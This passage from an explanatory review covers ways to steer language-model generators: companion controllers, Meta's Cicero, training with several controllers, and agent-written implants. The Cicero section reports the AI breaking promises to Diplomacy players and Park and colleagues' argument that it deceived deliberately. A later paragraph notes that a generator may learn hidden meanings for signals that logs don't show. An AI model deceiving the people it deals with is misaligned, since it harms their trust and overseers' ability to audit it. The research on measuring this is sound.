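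| Nature of consciousness | Drift | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Choosing a database | None (structured task) | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Designing an algorithm | None (structured task) | +0.77 | +0.73 |

They conclude that such a companion helps with repetitive and open-ended tasks but not with structured ones. The results vary by task but don't fit that pattern. Performance fell on one of the two repetitive tasks with both versions, and rose on one of the two structured tasks. Some of the published averages for the three kinds of task also don't match the individual results. For the language-model version on repetitive tasks, the published average is +0.37, but the two scores in the table average slightly below zero.

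The individual figures are weak too. Each comes from three runs with the companion and three without, and the agent's own model judged the quality. One figure, −0.82, appears three times in the table. The usual formula gives that value if one companion run scores lower and the other five runs all score the same.

In another test, the language-model version did not improve Qwen 2.5 1.5B or Llama 3.2 1B on any of three tasks, although it intervened about once per run. Khan and Khan suggest that models this small can't act on advice. That is plausible, but the test measured quality mainly by reply length, so it could have missed an improvement. Steering did change how a 1.5-billion-parameter model used tools in *ASA*, and written advice more than doubled a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MuSiQue. If there is a minimum size, it probably depends on the kind of signal.

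### Cicero: a writer trained on a planner's signals

A developer who can retrain the generator can combine a controller with fine-tuning. Meta did this in 2022 with Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy. In the game, seven players compete for territory. Before each turn they negotiate in private, making promises that aren't binding, and then they all reveal their moves at once.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, which combines a planner with a dialogue model. The planner predicts what each player will do and chooses Cicero's moves. It then gives the dialogue model an *intent*, made up of the moves planned for Cicero and the moves Cicero will try to get the recipient to make. The dialogue model turns the intent into a message, and filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would be bad strategy.

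To build the dialogue model, Meta fine-tuned a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on more than 40,000 games between people. Each message in the training data needed an intent label. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another model on games that seemed honest and had it predict the moves each message implied. They couldn't use the moves that followed as labels, because the player might have lied or later changed plans. In a small test, the predicted labels fitted the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

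Experts then rated messages for 126 game situations, before any filtering.

| The dialogue model sees | Fits the plan | Fits the state of the game | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 76% | 62% | 21% |
| Conversation and game | 83% | 84% | 29% |
| Conversation, game and intent | 93% | 87% | 37% |

The intents reduced the share of messages that contradicted the plan from 17% to 7%. The comparison doesn't show how much of this reduction required fine-tuning, since no version gave intents to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. A modern chat model might do nearly as well with the intended moves written in its prompt.

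Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league. It scored more than twice the average of the human players and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Most of this success seems to come from the planner. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games between copies of Cicero, only some of which could send messages. The most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centres, the territories that count towards victory, with a margin of error that included zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These games included no human players, against whom communication might matter more.

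Separating the planner from the writer was also meant to keep Cicero honest, because the writer based its messages on the move Cicero intended for the current turn. But the planner recalculated that move after every message, so Cicero could promise England support it planned to give, then change its plan after a message from Germany and attack England without warning. In 2023 Peter Park and colleagues argued that Cicero had also deceived players deliberately. In one of their examples Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then offered to protect England there.

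Wongkamjan and colleagues measured honesty in about two dozen games between Cicero and people. They extracted the promised moves from each message and counted a *broken commitment* when a promised move was missing from the player's final orders, so the count includes honest changes of plan. Players also marked messages they considered lies. Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, and people could reliably tell which player it was.

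A record of intents makes such behaviour easier to investigate. An auditor can compare the move Cicero planned when it made a promise with the move it finally made, and see whether the plan changed in between. The record can't make Cicero keep its promises, which would require a planner that penalizes breaking them.

### Training with several controllers

Cicero's dialogue model learned to follow one kind of signal from one planner. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (July 2026) tests whether a generator can learn to work with controllers it hasn't encountered. These controllers are programs that organise several calls to a model, for example to draft an answer, criticise it and revise it. They raise the same problem of fit between controller and generator, although they don't track a mood.

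The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,048 school mathematics problems with six controllers. At each training step, they picked one controller at random, ran it several times on the same problem, and used reinforcement learning to favour the runs that ended in a correct answer. One version of the training treated all the model's calls alike. A "balanced" version reduced the influence of roles, such as critic or judge, that would otherwise cause large changes to the model's weights. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over the controllers in each column.

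| Training | The six training controllers | New combinations of familiar roles | New roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 43.4 | 58.1 |
| One controller: reason step by step | 71.0 | 67.9 | 74.9 |
| One controller: state general principles first | 71.1 | 68.3 | 74.1 |
| Six controllers, plain | 73.5 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| Six controllers, balanced | 73.7 | 70.7 | 69.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from training with any suitable controller. Training with six controllers instead of one adds about two points on new combinations. On new roles, the plain version gains less than one point, which could easily be chance on a test of this size. The balanced version does worse there than training with a single controller. On the harder MATH-500, the plain version scores 1.6 points higher than training with step-by-step reasoning alone, for both kinds of unseen controller.

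Training with one unsuitable controller did much more harm. A model trained only for debates solved 71.9% of problems in a debate but 40.9% when reasoning alone. A generator fine-tuned to follow the support assistant's sidecar could become just as dependent on that sidecar's signals. Varying the signals during training is a reasonable precaution, though the experiment covered only mathematics and one small model.

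Steering can also improve models that have already been fine-tuned. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a steering vector fitted on mathematics. In tests of four of the trained models on programming problems, turning the vector on raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.5 to 3.0 percentage points.

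### Implants

In *Weight-Space Micromachines*, Papailiopoulos (2026) had a coding agent, Claude Code, write small modules, called *implants*, and attach them to frozen models. The agent ran the model, looked for mistakes with a regular pattern, wrote a module to fix them, and kept it if the scores rose. Each implant stays off until needed and, while off, leaves the model's output unchanged.

Some implants are tools, such as a calculator that raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from almost zero to 100%. Others resemble sidecars, like one that detects a likely mistake in the model's reasoning and makes the model reconsider. It raised accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics test from 52% to 56%.

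The main results are for Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small model. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 41% | 13% | not stated |
| Implants only | 55% | 35% | not stated |
| Reinforcement learning only | 54% | 46% | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning with implants attached | 60% | 48% | 80% |

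On BIG-Bench Hard, attaching implants to the frozen model improved results as much as training the model did, and combining the two improved them more than either alone. But the agent wrote implants to correct mistakes on these same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on tasks it never examined. Much larger models also make fewer mistakes that a small program can fix.

The order of training the generator and attaching implants matters to a developer who wants to keep the generator separate. When Papailiopoulos trained the model first and then attached eight implants, its GSM8K score rose from 68% to 83%, slightly higher than the 80% from training with implants attached. This shows that a generator can benefit from modules it wasn't trained with. It doesn't prove that training first is better, because the implants may not have been the same in both cases.

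Implants built for Qwen3-0.6B also worked in the 1.7-billion-parameter version, a little in the 4-billion-parameter version, and in some models from other families. Papailiopoulos had to refit their input and output connections for each model because networks represent numbers differently, though the arithmetic inside a calculator stays the same. A developer can likewise separate a sidecar's tension rule from its connections to the generator's activations, so that only the connections change with the model.

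### What the combination gives up

The developer of a frozen generator has already measured how often the generator refuses harmful requests, and thousands of other users have found some of its faults. Once the company fine-tunes the generator to follow a sidecar, those results are for a different model, so the company has to run its own safety tests, with the sidecar on and off.

Switching the sidecar off also no longer restores the original assistant. It leaves a fine-tuned model without the signals it was trained to use, and that model may behave worse than the one the company started with. Training on some conversations without signals should reduce this problem, and keeping a copy of the old weights lets the company restore the original model.

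Faults become harder to trace, because the generator may have learned a meaning for the signal that the log doesn't show. For example, when reinforcement learning rewards only the final result, the generator may learn to treat high tension as a cue to offer a refund. Bakhtin and colleagues limited this risk by training Cicero's writer on messages labelled with specific moves, so each intent kept a meaning that people could check against the board.

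Training the generator to follow the sidecar also makes it harder to upgrade either one separately. A new generator needs its own fine-tuning before it can follow the existing sidecar properly, and a redesigned sidecar may send signals that the generator wasn't trained on. A company that expects to change models twice a year may therefore prefer a frozen generator with slightly weaker control. A company that runs its own model for several years can spread the cost of training over many more conversations.
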